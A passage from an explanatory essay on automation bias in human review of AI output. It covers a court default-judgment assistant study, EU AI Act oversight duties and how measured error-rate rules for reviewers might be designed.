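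The first part of this case fits the coding experiment and the simulator studies well. There is less evidence that overseers get worse with time. Mitchell and colleagues rely on developers' accounts of their own boredom, research into how AI use affects critical thinking, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. None of these shows the same reviewers catching fewer of an agent's errors after months of use. The training loop is plausible, and they present it as a potential mechanism.

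Some of their remedies also have a mixed record. They recommend that people record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, but this brought no benefit in the heart-sound experiment. They recommend training, which reduced some errors among Skitka's students but not among professional crews. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, as airport software does with images of weapons. Doing this repeatedly over a year would test their central claim directly.

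Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations, logs and interfaces will solve the problem. But they reply that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or supply expertise a user lacks. Experiments are needed to show how much improved tools can help, and a recent one gives the objection some support.

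### A tool that makes checking easier

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. They have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements under study.

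In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this work and randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. The assistant uses a language model to find relevant passages, and software confirms that each passage appears in the filing. It recommends whether to find a requirement satisfied and links to the highlighted text. The students were reviewing court filings, not AI output, so the catch rate here is the share of defective filings they rejected.

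The table covers the five requirements on which any of the 204 reviewed cases had defects. We calculated the column for approving every case without reading it.

| Requirement | Defects | Right if approved unread | Right without AI | Right with AI | Justified rejections, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 84% | 78% | 88% | 41% → 57% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 91% | 85% | 92% | 34% → 57% |
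| Request matches complaint | 18 | 91% | 90% | 91% | 46% → 49% |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 93% | 86% | 95% | 30% → 57% |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 97% | 88% | 93% | 12% → 21% |

For each of the five requirements, fewer than half of the students' rejections were justified when they worked without the assistant, so they made more wrong decisions than someone who approved everything. With the assistant, more than half were justified for three of the five. There is still reason to read each case before approving it, because a wrongful judgment can lead to a debtor losing part of their wages, while a wrongful rejection may only delay the plaintiff.

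The students became better at telling good filings from bad with the assistant. On defects that should have prevented judgment, they rejected 82% of the 11 invalid cases with the assistant and 73% without it, a difference of one case. They accepted 91% of valid cases with it and 82% without it. Catches rose most clearly for requests that exceeded what the complaint had asked for. Students rejected 94% of these 18 requests with the assistant and 61% without it, though they accepted a slightly smaller share of valid cases. Students with the assistant also took about 26% less time per requirement.

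Students who used the assistant corrected most of its mistakes. But in a few cases they followed a wrong recommendation where unaided students had judged correctly, so some over-reliance remained.

The task suited this kind of help because each case had about 55 pages, the students had a checklist, and confirming a quotation takes less time than finding it. Reviewers have no such shortcut when they check an agent's record of several hundred actions or a brief that leaves out a precedent. The session also lasted only four hours, including training, so it doesn't show what happens over months of use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court that could show this.

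### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal justice. Under Article 14, the companies that provide these systems must enable overseers "to remain aware" of possible automation bias. The Act does not require overseers to meet a catch rate, or require a test of whether awareness changes what they do. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

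Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could meet. They argue that providers must also assess whether their measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. That interpretation is reasonable, but no court has confirmed it. The simulator evidence supports their stricter reading, since lessons about automation bias did not reduce the student crews' omission errors.

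The duty also falls only on providers, who control the interface and the instructions. The organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, can influence the bias too, because they control workload, staffing and training. Article 26 obliges deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty for the factors they control.

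Enforcement would be difficult. One wrong decision can't prove bias, because people also make mistakes for other reasons, and re-creating the work in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Often there is also no agreed right answer. Suppose a hiring system selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, and its provider regards any ratio below 80% between the two selection rates as unfair. The ratio here is 75%, so the output is wrong by that standard. An overseer might still judge it fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use neither standard. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers could protect themselves by encouraging overseers to reject too much, which would raise f in the formula.

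The EDPS explains, without interpreting the law, why appointing an overseer may achieve little. Overseers need relevant information, a way to intervene, the authority to use it and the intention to protect the people affected. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. An adviser who recognised an error might therefore have had to leave it in place.

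The EDPS also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed 95% of its recommendations. As with hospital overrides, we can't tell from that figure alone whether they were using good judgement or acting out of habit. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a more informative experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, so their review gave little protection against discrimination.

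New York has a similar gap in its court rules. Since June 2026, judges there have been able to adopt a model rule requiring anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully, and a signature certifies that they did. Williams calls this substituting process for evidence. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material despite their firm's written policy of independently verifying AI output.

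### What a rule based on measured rates would have to specify

A minimum catch rate would be a poor rule by itself, because reviewers can meet it by rejecting more output. A limit on the error rate after review would be harder to game. Suppose the limit is 2%, reviewers reject 1% of correct output and each of those rejections becomes an error. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers have to catch at least 79% of its errors. If it is wrong 3% of the time, 66% is enough, and a tool that is wrong 2% of the time meets the limit with no review at all. So no single catch rate would suit every tool. Regulators would need to know the tool's error rate, how often reviewers catch errors and reject correct output, and what happens to rejected output.

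A rule for human review would also have to define an error. For a legal brief, it would need to specify whether errors are counted by document, citation or argument, and who decides what is correct when lawyers disagree. Serious errors should have a separate limit, or a reviewer could pass by catching misspellings while overlooking false precedents. Omissions need their own test, with material deliberately left out, because a high catch rate for false statements doesn't show whether reviewers notice missing material.

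The conditions of the test matter as much as the threshold. The test should use the people who do the work, with their usual caseload and time limits, and the planted errors should be about as rare and as plausible as real ones. With errors that rare, reviewers would have to go through thousands of outputs to meet enough of them for a precise result. A regulator could allow more frequent planted errors and require a margin above the threshold to compensate, but it would first need evidence on how much the higher frequency inflates the result.

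Any certificate would also need an expiry date. Williams notes that a model's performance can change even within a named version, and that a change in the law can make an unchanged tool wrong. A new model may make fewer but more convincing errors, so the old catch rate would no longer apply. The provider could publish the tool's error rate for each task and supply test cases, but only the deployer can measure its own staff. The rule would therefore need to assign duties to both. It would also need to specify whether an employer may use the results against individual reviewers, because reviewers who fear this might reject anything doubtful to protect their scores.
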